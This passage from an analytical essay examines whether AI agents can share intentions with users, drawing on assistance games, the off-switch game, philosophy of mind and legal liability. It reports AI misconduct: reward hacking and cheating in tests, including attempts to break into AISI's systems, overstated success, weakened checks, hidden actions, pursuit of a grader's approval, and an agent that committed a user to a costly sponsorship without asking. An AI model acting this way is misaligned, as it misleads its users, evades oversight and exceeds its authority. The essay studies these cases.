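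Tests may also encourage exploits, because they offer a score and sometimes no honest way to get it. AISI accidentally set one impossible task, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. An agent might treat a test as a game in which anything that works is allowed. However, Rogero also describes a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce. Agents in those sessions often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2 per cent of sessions contained a severe case.

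Researchers could test each explanation by changing one thing:

| Explanation | What to change or measure | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the goal | State the purpose and rule out the shortcut | Cheating mostly stops |
| It made a plain error | Count errors that lower the score as well as those that raise it | Errors don't favour a higher score |
| The test invited the exploit | Give the same work outside a test, and accept "I couldn't do it" as an answer | Cheating becomes rare |
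| It was pursuing the grader's approval | Set the grader against the user, then swap their preferences | The agent follows the grader both times |

METR's rewordings were a test of the first kind, and they didn't stop the cheating. Højmark and colleagues ran the fourth kind of test on versions of o3 that the public never used.

An agent may also have learned a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without representing the grader at all. It would then keep skipping tests whatever it believed about the grader. The programmer gets unreliable code either way, but the agent's developer would need to know whether the cause was a habit or the pursuit of the grader's approval. Penalising a habit in training may be enough to remove it, but an agent that pursues approval may respond to the penalty by learning what the new grader rewards.

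## How can a system be designed to find out what its user wants?

An agent that edits the timer is pursuing a fixed target, the grader's score, regardless of the programmer's purpose. Some designers instead have the system start out uncertain about the user's goal, so that it has to find out what the goal is. The system can guess the goal, ask the user or leave her alone, and any of these can turn out badly.

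### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz, describes how software can choose whether to act, ask the user or do nothing. In a mixed-initiative program, either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz, whose Lumière project estimated what users of office software wanted, tested the method in a program called LookOut. It read each email as its user opened it and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

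The same reasoning applies to the trip to the pharmacy. Suppose an assistant in the car calculates that the driver will probably arrive after six, and finds another pharmacy that stays open later. Switching the route helps her if any pharmacy will do. If her medicine is waiting at the first one, switching costs her whatever chance she still had of collecting it. Let a correct switch be worth 10, a wrong one −30, and leaving the route alone 0. Asking costs 2, because it distracts her, and reveals what she wants. If p is the probability that any pharmacy will do, the expected values are:

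- Switching: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30.
- Asking first: 10p − 2, because the assistant then switches only if she agrees.
- Doing nothing: 0.

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p is more than 2, which means p is above 0.2. Asking is better than switching when 10p − 2 is more than 40p − 30, which means p is below 28/30, or about 0.93. So the assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.93, and switch without asking when it is above 0.93. If the assistant cannot ask, it should switch whenever p is above 0.75.

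These thresholds depend on the situation. If the driver is merging onto a motorway and the penalty for asking a question is 8, asking is never the best choice, however unsure the assistant is. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, and that failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry. He also recommends "doing less" when the system is uncertain. For example, when LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week and let her choose.

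The calculation also needs an accurate p. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-4.1 gave its placements an average probability of 97 per cent, but 53 per cent were right. An assistant that took p to be 0.97 would switch the route and expect to gain 8.8. If p were actually 0.53, on average it would lose 8.8, whereas asking would gain 3.3.

### Inferring a goal from actions

A system can estimate p from what the user does. Bayes' rule says how much an action should change the probability of each goal she might have:

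P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the assistant starts with a 60 per cent chance that any pharmacy will do and a 40 per cent chance that the medicine is waiting at the first one. The driver then passes a nearer pharmacy without stopping. Suppose also that people do this 20 per cent of the time if any pharmacy will do, and 90 per cent of the time if their medicine is waiting elsewhere. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that any pharmacy will do is now 0.12 out of 0.48, or 25 per cent, so the assistant should still ask. If she passes another nearer pharmacy, the chance falls to about 7 per cent, and the assistant should leave her alone.

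The update depends on the accuracy of the 20 and 90 per cent figures, which have to come from some model of how people behave. The second step also treats the two pharmacies as separate evidence. But she may have passed both because she hates parking on busy roads, in which case the assistant would have become confident for a bad reason.

So far, the assistant only observes the driver. When people do something together, each also knows that the other is watching. Tao Gao and colleagues have proposed a model of this called the "Imagined We". Each participant imagines both of them as a single agent, infers that agent's goal from what both have done so far, and then does their own part of the plan to reach it. Suppose two people are clearing up after a party and one lifts one end of a table. The other infers that "we" are moving the table and takes the far end, which makes the first person more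 confident that they are. In the researchers' simulated hunts, players who began with different ideas about which prey they were chasing could settle on one this way.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put inference and action together in a game for two players, a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. It consists of:

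- the possible states of the world and the actions open to each player;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives both players the same reward for the state s and their actions a_H and a_R;
- θ, which stands for what the human wants and which only she knows;
- the probabilities of the various starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

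Both players try to maximize the total reward. The robot should help the human satisfy her desires rather than copy them. If it observes that she wants coffee every morning, it should help her get coffee, not start wanting it itself.

Both players do better when the robot knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a separate rule for either. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

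Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no other information would infer that she prefers paperclips, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51. She does her own job slightly worse to show the robot what she wants, and designers should expect real users to do this too.

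The same group's *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) explains why a robot of this kind would let someone stop it. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for her response, or switch itself off. If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. In the pharmacy example, where asking carries no penalty, switching the route at once is worth 6 when p is 0.9, while proposing the switch and letting her refuse is worth 9.

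But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. If the driver in the pharmacy example judges correctly with probability q, proposing the change is worth 9q − 3(1 − q) = 12q − 3. That beats acting at once only if she is right more than 75 per cent of the time. If the assistant is 99 per cent sure that any pharmacy will do, it should defer to her only if she is right more than about 97 per cent of the time. An overconfident machine would therefore override people who were right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result: with an imperfectly rational human, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

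Critics object that all of this requires a correct model of how people behave. If the robot misunderstands how someone's actions relate to her wishes, more observations may only make it more confident in the wrong answer. In the original game, the human was perfectly rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to drop that assumption, but the robot still needs some model of how the human chooses her actions.

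### Building a house without the blueprint

Early tests of assistance games were tiny, with around ten possible goals and tasks such as collecting lemons on a grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with more than 10^400 possible goals, set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house they are building. They gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point when either does so incorrectly. They can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the design of the house from what the human builds.

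An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it tried early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and the program then searches possible sequences of actions for one that should work well given those predictions.

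Training took far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed simulated humans. They built eight kinds, some from recordings of five people building houses. Two kinds chose actions purely to finish the house and completed at least 96 per cent of it in five minutes, while real people completed 42 per cent. Assistants trained with these two did worst, which supports the critics. The best assistants were trained with simulated humans that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. The recordings covered only 18 building sessions, so a usable model of human behaviour doesn't always require much data, at least for building with blocks.

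Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero could often infer which others were wrong and break those too.

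This is a strong result, but the blueprint made the task easier. The human's goal was fixed from the start, and during training the program could check every block against it. Someone who wants help with a eulogy has no blueprint, and may only find out what she wants to say by writing it.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest playing the same kind of game with a language model, with messages as the actions and a hidden description of the user's task as θ. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had just tried something close to this. They wanted to correct the incentive to guess that comes from rating replies one at a time. Their training works as follows:

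1. The model writes a possible reply to the conversation so far.
2. A second language model, which plays a user and has been given that user's goal, continues the conversation with it for a turn or two.
3. The program scores the conversation. It adds points for success at the task and for how well the model engaged the user, as judged by another language model, and subtracts points for length.
4. It averages the scores over several possible continuations, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

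A question can now earn a high score, because the user's answer improves the replies that come after it.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way and had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person got the trained model, the original, or the original with instructions to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. The original with instructions worked less well than the trained model, and one person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

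The trained model also asked unnecessary questions, and one user said that it wanted information she had already given. In a separate test, the researchers gave several models questions about a text, some ambiguous and some clear:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

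Whether CollabLLM or GPT-4o does better depends on how often users' questions are ambiguous. If asking a needless clarifying question is as bad as failing to ask a necessary one, CollabLLM makes fewer mistakes only when more than about 38 per cent of users' questions are ambiguous. If failing to ask is ten times as bad, that threshold drops to about 6 per cent. CollabLLM's extra questions could therefore be worthwhile for someone drafting a contract but a nuisance for someone looking up a date.

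### Are simulated users realistic enough?

A model trained with simulated users may learn to please only them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, which is the usual method. Another was a language model further trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

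In the study, 283 people wrote short texts and compared two assistants' replies at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the realistic user 58.1 per cent of the time. Suh and colleagues think role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

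This seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing user and still helped real people. The two studies differed in their models, scoring and how they measured satisfaction, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Suh and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about tests that use only simulated users. In conversations with the role-playing user, the assistant trained with that user scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the realistic user scored 88.7. In conversations with the realistic user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively.

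Researchers are now trying to get feedback, as well as messages, from realistic simulated users. The simulated user in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) writes messages and also rates each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The assistant learns from the notes, but in conversation it sees only what the user has written.

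### Users who don't know what they want yet

Asking users what they want works only if they know. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants help with a personal essay and finds the first draft wrong, but can't say why. She can't answer when the model asks what tone she wants. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, she realises that she wants to reveal something personal in a restrained way. An assistance game assumes that she knew this from the start.

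Kim and colleagues therefore built a simulated user who starts with only vague wishes. She may know that she wants a story with an animal in it, but not yet that she wants a pet, or that the pet should be a cat. She can't answer the question "What kind of animal?", but if the model suggests a cat, or writes a draft with a dog in it, she may recognise what she would like. The model gets a point for each wish it helps her discover, minus a penalty for long replies. This teaches it to offer several options while her wishes are vague and to refine one once they are specific.

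In simulated creative writing, the best version of the researchers' model uncovered 45 per cent of the user's wishes that counted towards the score, compared with 39 per cent for the same model given only instructions to do so. CollabLLM did slightly worse than the model it was built from, because it kept asking questions the simulated user couldn't answer. That partly reflects how the researchers designed the simulated user.

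There is less evidence from real users. Seventy-five people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84 per cent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the original model and 72 per cent for the original model with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25. Some users felt DiscoverLLM had anticipated their thoughts. Others found its options overwhelming, or thought it changed too much: "the AI removed all of an idea, when I asked it to adjust it."

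Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may start without even a latent wish and form one entirely during the conversation. The assistant then has more influence over what they end up wanting. A user might give a high satisfaction score whether the assistant had helped her find her own idea or talked her into one that was easy to write.

### What partners have to tell each other

Suppose two people are searching a park for a lost dog, and one of them finds it. If each only wanted the dog found, he could now take it home and leave her searching. In the early 1990s, the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined joint intentions in a way that rules this out. Somewhat simplified, two parties are jointly committed to a goal when:

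- both want to achieve it, and they mutually believe that they haven't yet;
- each will keep pursuing it until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that there is no longer any point;
- if one of them privately comes to believe any of these things, that party takes on the new goal of making sure the other knows.

An assistant in an assistance game will often tell its partner what it has learned too, because a partner who searches for a dog that is already home is wasting effort. But it tells her only if it calculates that doing so is worthwhile. Suppose it learns that the pharmacy she is driving to has closed early. If it estimates that the news would distract her and that she will find out in ten minutes anyway, it may say nothing. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, it would have to try to tell her.

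Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans, also from the 1990s, concerns how partners divide up work. Under the theory, partners must agree on how to do the task or be committed to working that out. Someone must intend to do each part, and the others must believe that person can do it. Each partner must also intend that the *others* succeed at their parts. If a programmer is writing a payment page while an agent tidies the database behind it, renaming a column might make the database neater but break her page. An agent that met Grosz and Kraus's conditions would leave the column alone or check with her first.

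Poelitz and colleagues argue that this kind of joint planning will matter more as AI systems work for longer on their own. It doesn't require long discussions at the start. They draw on the principle of least collaborative effort, the idea that people in conversation try to minimize their combined work. It is often easier to say something rough and see whether the other person objects than to compose a perfect message.

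### Announcing a plan

An agent can apply this principle by saying what it is about to do and going ahead unless the user objects. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, offer designers a framework for such announcements, with three choices:

- **What to communicate.** The agent can report its current state, its reasons, or what it plans to do next. A cleaning robot might project its path onto the floor.
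- **The level of the task.** An announcement can concern the next movement, the next few steps or the overall goal.
- **How to communicate it.** Light, sound and vibration suit different places. A spoken warning is no use in a loud factory.

They recommend giving more detail during planning and in unfamiliar tasks, and less when someone has to react quickly, because too much information can overwhelm people. They base this guidance on earlier research and don't test whether agents that follow it cause fewer misunderstandings.

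In the pharmacy example, announcing the switch can be better than asking about it. Suppose p is 0.9 and hearing "I'm switching to the pharmacy on Mill Street" reduces the value to the driver by only 0.5. If she catches a fraction v of the wrong switches in time, announcing is worth 9 − 3(1 − v) − 0.5, while asking is worth 7. So announcing is better only if she catches more than half of the wrong switches.

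In the puzzle experiments, people caught fewer than half of the wrong placements when they had an exact description of the piece, but 70 per cent when they could see the board. When an agent edits files or books flights, showing the user the actual changes or the itinerary may therefore protect her better than a fluent summary of the plan.

### Learning about the user without asking

An assistant that had read the driver's messages might already know that her medicine was waiting, and wouldn't need to ask. LookOut learned about its users by storing the emails they read and noting whether they then opened their calendars. It could also time how long they spent on a message before they did, so that it didn't offer help too early. Horvitz let users decide when it should learn from them and how sure it had to be before it asked or acted.

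LookOut did this for one task in one program. An assistant meant to understand why someone was going to a pharmacy, or dreading lunch with her parents, would need to know about her health and her family. The more it knows, the fewer questions it has to ask, but its records can mislead it. If she has been collecting prescriptions for her mother, it may conclude that she is ill herself and act on that with great confidence.

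A designer can include intrusion as a separate penalty in the calculation. If the driver minds the assistant reading her messages more than she minds being interrupted, the assistant should ask her, even when it could look up the answer.

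## Can a machine share an intention, or only be used as a tool?

Suppose an assistant learns what the driver wants without prying, asks only when it should, and finds a pharmacy that is still open. Sloman and Fernbach would still call it a tool, because they think no machine can share a goal. Philosophers have given several reasons for this view. Some, if sound, would show that a machine can't mean or want anything, while others concern only what people who act together owe each other.

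### Borrowed meaning

A route planner's map represents the pharmacy only because people let certain numbers stand for it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that the symbols in a computer have only the meaning people give them. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which shapes to pass back. To them, he seems to be answering questions in fluent Chinese. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any Chinese.

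If Searle is right, a machine can't share an intention because it can't have one. Its symbols for the pharmacy and the closing time would mean something only to the driver.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies. The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say his head would now contain a second system that understood Chinese, even though he couldn't tell. The thought experiment can't settle this, because it depends on our intuitions about a feat of memory that no human could perform.

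The robot reply is to connect the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for a pharmacy is linked to real pharmacies. Searle answers that the camera images would reach the man in the room as more symbols he can't read. Engineers have since built such robots. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) mentions a Google system in which a language model controls a robotic limb and can pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter.

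Searle allowed that a machine might understand, but only if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, which he thought no program could provide by itself. Strasser and Wilby object in *The AI-Stance* (2023) that the way living things are agents may be only one of several possible ways. Strasser adds in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (2024) that accounts like Searle's don't explain what the missing quality is or how to tell when it is present.

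His argument also gives the driver no reason to expect mistakes. The man in the room answers perfectly, so a machine that understood nothing in Searle's sense could still suggest the right pharmacy every time.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller do expect mistakes. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other person invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, the octopus can't say anything useful because it has never seen a catapult or anything else on the islands. As Freire and colleagues explain, Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and they argue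 that text alone can't teach this relation.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. A separate program, trained to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, got only 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. Freire and colleagues add that changing this internal representation of the board changed the model's moves, so the model was using it. An Othello board is much simpler than a person's reasons for a trip, but the experiment shows that a model can learn about something it has only indirect evidence of.

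On Grice's account, a speaker who means something intends her hearer to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because he recognises the intention. An octopus that knew all about catapults might still lack such intentions, and so not mean anything by its messages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Grindrod replies that words can take their meaning from a language that already exists. A language model is arguably using such a language, unlike an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand.

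The philosopher Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, accepts that models lack the intentions Grice described but denies that taking part in language requires them. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without intending that her mother recognize her intentions.

The philosopher Attah suggests that models have communicative intentions in the weak sense of having "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". Roughly, a speaker means what they say if they could have said many other things instead. Freire and colleagues doubt that a wide choice of outputs is enough. ELIZA also had several replies to choose from, so on Attah's account it would seem to have meant something too, if only a little.

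Leighton has a more useful reply, based on Warneken's experiment with 18-month-olds. The children could barely talk, yet they tried to bring back a partner who had stopped playing. If Warneken is right that they shared a goal with their partner, then sharing a goal doesn't require the elaborate intentions that Grice described.

### Nothing at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that people can follow a story about pride or shame because they have something at stake in their own lives, and that a machine has nothing at stake. The brother in the car remembers the other pharmacy because he wants his sister to get her medicine. On Haugeland's view, a machine could produce the same sentence, but not because it wanted her to get the medicine.

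Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, reaches a similar conclusion but starts from a standard that is generous to machines. Under this standard, which he takes from Dennett, a thing has beliefs if attributing them reliably predicts what it does. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac had married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked where Sally should go if she wanted to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, had married, and it again answered Berdychiv. The practical way to predict such answers is to assume that ChatGPT believes Balzac married there, so Frankish credits it with that belief and millions of others.

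Frankish doesn't credit a language model with many desires, though. Dennett's method attributes to a thing the desires it ought to have, given its needs. A thirsty animal ought to want water, but a language model doesn't need anything. Frankish therefore gives it a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game by producing replies that are cooperative by human standards. On this view, the model isn't trying to inform or advise anyone.

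Frankish attributes more desires to people than to chatbots because people's words fit into a great deal of other behaviour. In 2024, most chatbots did little except write. Agents now edit files, run tests and book flights, and Goldstein and Levinstein think someone who follows Dennett would naturally describe a coding agent as wanting to satisfy the user's specification. So by Frankish's standard, an agent can have more than one desire if attributing them to it helps to predict what it does.

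The desire that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not be the one its user hopes for. Højmark and colleagues could predict the behaviour of some versions of o3 better from what the models believed a grader wanted than from what they believed OpenAI's leadership wanted. I therefore keep part of Haugeland's worry. A person who helps a friend usually has several reasons to continue, such as affection, reputation and the hope of help in return. A machine's concern for its user's goal depends on its training and instructions, and if those fail, it may have no other reason to help.

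### Does sharing take consciousness?

Sloman and Fernbach think that sharing a goal requires awareness, which nobody knows how to program. Zhang and Varshney defend a stronger version of this claim in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025). In their example, a playwright and an actor are creating a play. Each understands their own part and knows that the other understands what they are doing together. Zhang and Varshney call this mutual awareness "consciousness of consciousness", a phrase from the philosopher Sebastian Rödl. If the playwright replaces the actor with an AI voice, he may get an excellent performance, but Zhang and Varshney think he is now working alone, even if the machine models human minds perfectly.

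They accept that partners needn't understand everything. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can defer to the captain, who does. They say nobody can defer to a machine this way because it has no understanding.

Bratman's conditions don't mention experience. For him, an intention is a state with a certain function. It rules out conflicting plans, prompts its owner to work out the means, and lasts long enough to coordinate her later actions. None of this obviously requires a feeling. The condition that intentions be out in the open is harder to meet, since each party must know what the other intends. But on Bratman's view, much of this can stay implicit.

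"Awareness" is also ambiguous. It can mean having experiences, and Sloman and Fernbach are right that nobody knows how to program those. It can also mean keeping track of what you and your partner each know, which their argument about coordination seems to need. Programmers have had a limited form of this for decades, such as the Toronto group's record of what a railway passenger knew about her gate. GPT-4.1 did this badly in the puzzle experiments, but that doesn't show that no program can do it well.

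If sharing an intention requires experience, present machines almost certainly can't do it. Freire and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In another survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, a 25 per cent chance that they would by 2034, and a 70 per cent chance that they would by 2100. So most of these researchers wouldn't treat the lack of consciousness as permanent, though Zhang and Varshney seem to.

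The dispute may partly be about the purpose of sharing an intention. The brother's suggestion would have been just as useful if he had felt nothing. Zhang and Varshney could agree with that and still say that his company mattered too.

### What a machine could owe

Gilbert's account raises a different problem. Her walkers, Jack and Sue, owe each other something, and it is hard to see how a machine could owe anybody anything. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A language model responds to norms when it corrects a mistake after a user objects. To own a norm, it would have to treat its statements as commitments that others could hold it to. Strasser and Wilby add that it seems senseless to blame or forgive a machine, and that nobody knows how to punish one.

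One reply is that sharing an intention doesn't always create obligations, as Bratman's string quartet was meant to show. Another is that small children do things jointly with adults before anyone can hold them fully responsible. A user can also hold the company that runs an agent responsible, but then the company owes her something, not the agent.

Gilbert's obligations are also mutual, so if a programmer and her agent shared an intention, she would wrong it by closing her laptop halfway through a job without its agreement. Hardly anyone believes that, and people have good reason not to build agents that insist on agreeing first, because an off switch that requires the machine's consent is a poor safeguard. This is the strongest argument so far that present machines don't share intentions with their users, at least if Gilbert is right about what sharing is.

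Gilbert may be right about some joint activities and not others. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, argues that no single approach covers everything people do together, partly because people can deliberately follow different theories. Two flatmates who had just read Bratman could write down the intentions he lists and wash the dishes accordingly. If Butterfill is right, a machine that could never walk with someone in Gilbert's sense might still meet Bratman's conditions.

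### Bratman's conditions, applied

The table compares a driver using a basic route planner with a programmer building a payment page with a current coding agent.

| Condition | Route planner | Present agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | **Unmet.** It calculates a route and has no record of a joint trip. | **Disputed.** It writes a plan and follows it over many steps, but may not have a stable goal. |
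| Each intends this partly because of the other's intention | **Unmet.** It has her address but not her intention. | **Partly met.** It works on the page because she asked, but some agents have pursued a score instead. |
| Their sub-plans mesh, and they respond to each other | **Partly met.** It reroutes after a missed turn, but directs her back from a stop for cupcakes. | **Partly met.** It revises its plan when she objects, but may not ask before breaking her half of the work. |
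| Each keeps the intention if and only if the other does | **Unmet.** It stops when she cancels, but not when she merely changes her mind. | **Partly met.** It usually stops when she tells it to, but may not notice that she has given up. |
| All of this is out in the open | **Unmet.** It has no record of what she knows. | **Disputed.** Both have the conversation, but agents have hidden what they did, and philosophers disagree about whether a model knows anything. |

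The first row matters most, because the others depend on it. Goldstein and Levinstein, who think models do represent the world, leave open whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. They give three reasons for doubt about agents:

- Users set an agent's goals. This seems weak to me, since employees get many of their goals from a manager and can still intend to achieve them.
- Each session starts from nothing, so an agent has no lasting beliefs. Some newer agents do keep a memory between sessions.
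- An agent's behaviour comes from its original training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order among them. Its apparent goals may therefore be a patchwork. This is the most serious doubt, and it fits the evidence that a model can state a user's goal and then act against it.

Counting the marks in the table can't settle the question, because Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Philosophers who take broadly his approach also disagree about what is required. Butterfill lists six disputed features, including common knowledge between the parties. If each is either required or not, there are 64 possible theories.

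Warneken's experiment suggests a more practical test, which is to stop cooperating and see what the machine does. An ordinary chatbot does nothing when its user falls silent, because the program runs only when a message arrives. Some personal agents now run on a schedule and could message a silent user. A reminder alone wouldn't show much, since a calendar can send one. It would be better evidence of a shared intention if the agent could tell whether the user was stuck, busy or no longer interested, and responded differently in each case.

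### Between tool and partner

Several philosophers think the choice between tool and partner is too crude. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, distinguish four kinds of interaction:

- **Coordination.** The human and the machine have separate objectives but take account of each other.
- **Collaboration.** They work towards a common goal that the human has set, and people have anticipated everything the machine might do.
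- **Cooperation.** They work towards a common goal that the human has set, but the machine may do things nobody anticipated.
- **Social partnership.** The parties are broadly equals who act intentionally, as two people can.

A route planner collaborates in this sense, a coding agent cooperates, and the driver and her brother are social partners. Schmidt and Loidolt use the term "shared goal" in all three cases, but for the two machines they mean only that human and machine work towards the same result, without any mutual commitment.

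The categories are useful because a user can be wrong about which one applies. If an agent edits the timer to get a high score, the user thinks they are cooperating when they are only coordinating, because the agent has its own objective and takes account of hers only where it has to.

Strasser and Wilby propose a minimal kind of joint action in which the partners can have very unequal abilities. They argue against the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that an intention makes sense only as part of a large web of beliefs. On his view, someone can't intend to pour coffee without believing that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants act with others long before they have such a web, which they acquire gradually.

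Strasser and Wilby suggest that in joint action with a machine, people should treat it as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. It can be expert at getting somewhere but is "completely silent" on whether to go. That describes a route planner well but fits a current language model less well, since the model's reply to a driver can include the advice that returning a library book isn't worth two hours in traffic. Strasser and Wilby could reply that the model is still working from ends the driver already has, such as not wasting her day. But people often reconsider their own plans in the same way.

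Strasser has also worked with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel on what they call quasi-social interaction. A person who chats with a language model uses her social skills and treats it partly as she would another person. They think this can be more than make-believe if the machine has features that make her reactions appropriate. Strasser's minimal joint actions require that each side anticipate the other to some extent, that they exchange information, and that at least the human have some sense of commitment.

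This last condition seems too weak. A driver who trusts her route planner to get her to her destination by six feels that they are working together. If that feeling helps make the trip a joint action, then the mistake that Sloman and Fernbach warn about would become partly true because she makes it. An account of joint action should let us say that she is wrong to expect a commitment from the planner, even if we also say that they are doing something together.

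### Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

Philosophers disagree about these cases, but the law still has to settle who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. In *Acting with AI*, the legal scholar Yao (2026) uses Bratman's conditions to address that question. Yao says that agents have no shared intentions or commitments but create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of a long conversation, so people treat them as partners and check their work less.

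In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

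In Bratman's terms, Heyneman and the agent had the same goal, but their sub-plans didn't mesh. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. American law generally doesn't make a client liable for a contractor's wrongful methods if the client specified only the result. By analogy, the company that built or ran the agent may be liable if it let the agent commit Heyneman to large payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent that authority.

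Yao reaches different results when the parties' roles differ:

- Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Here people carried out what a machine had supplied, so Yao asks whether they had what they needed to check it. If the program had clearly marked the citations as unverified, the lawyers would bear most of the blame. If it had presented them as real, the developer might share it.
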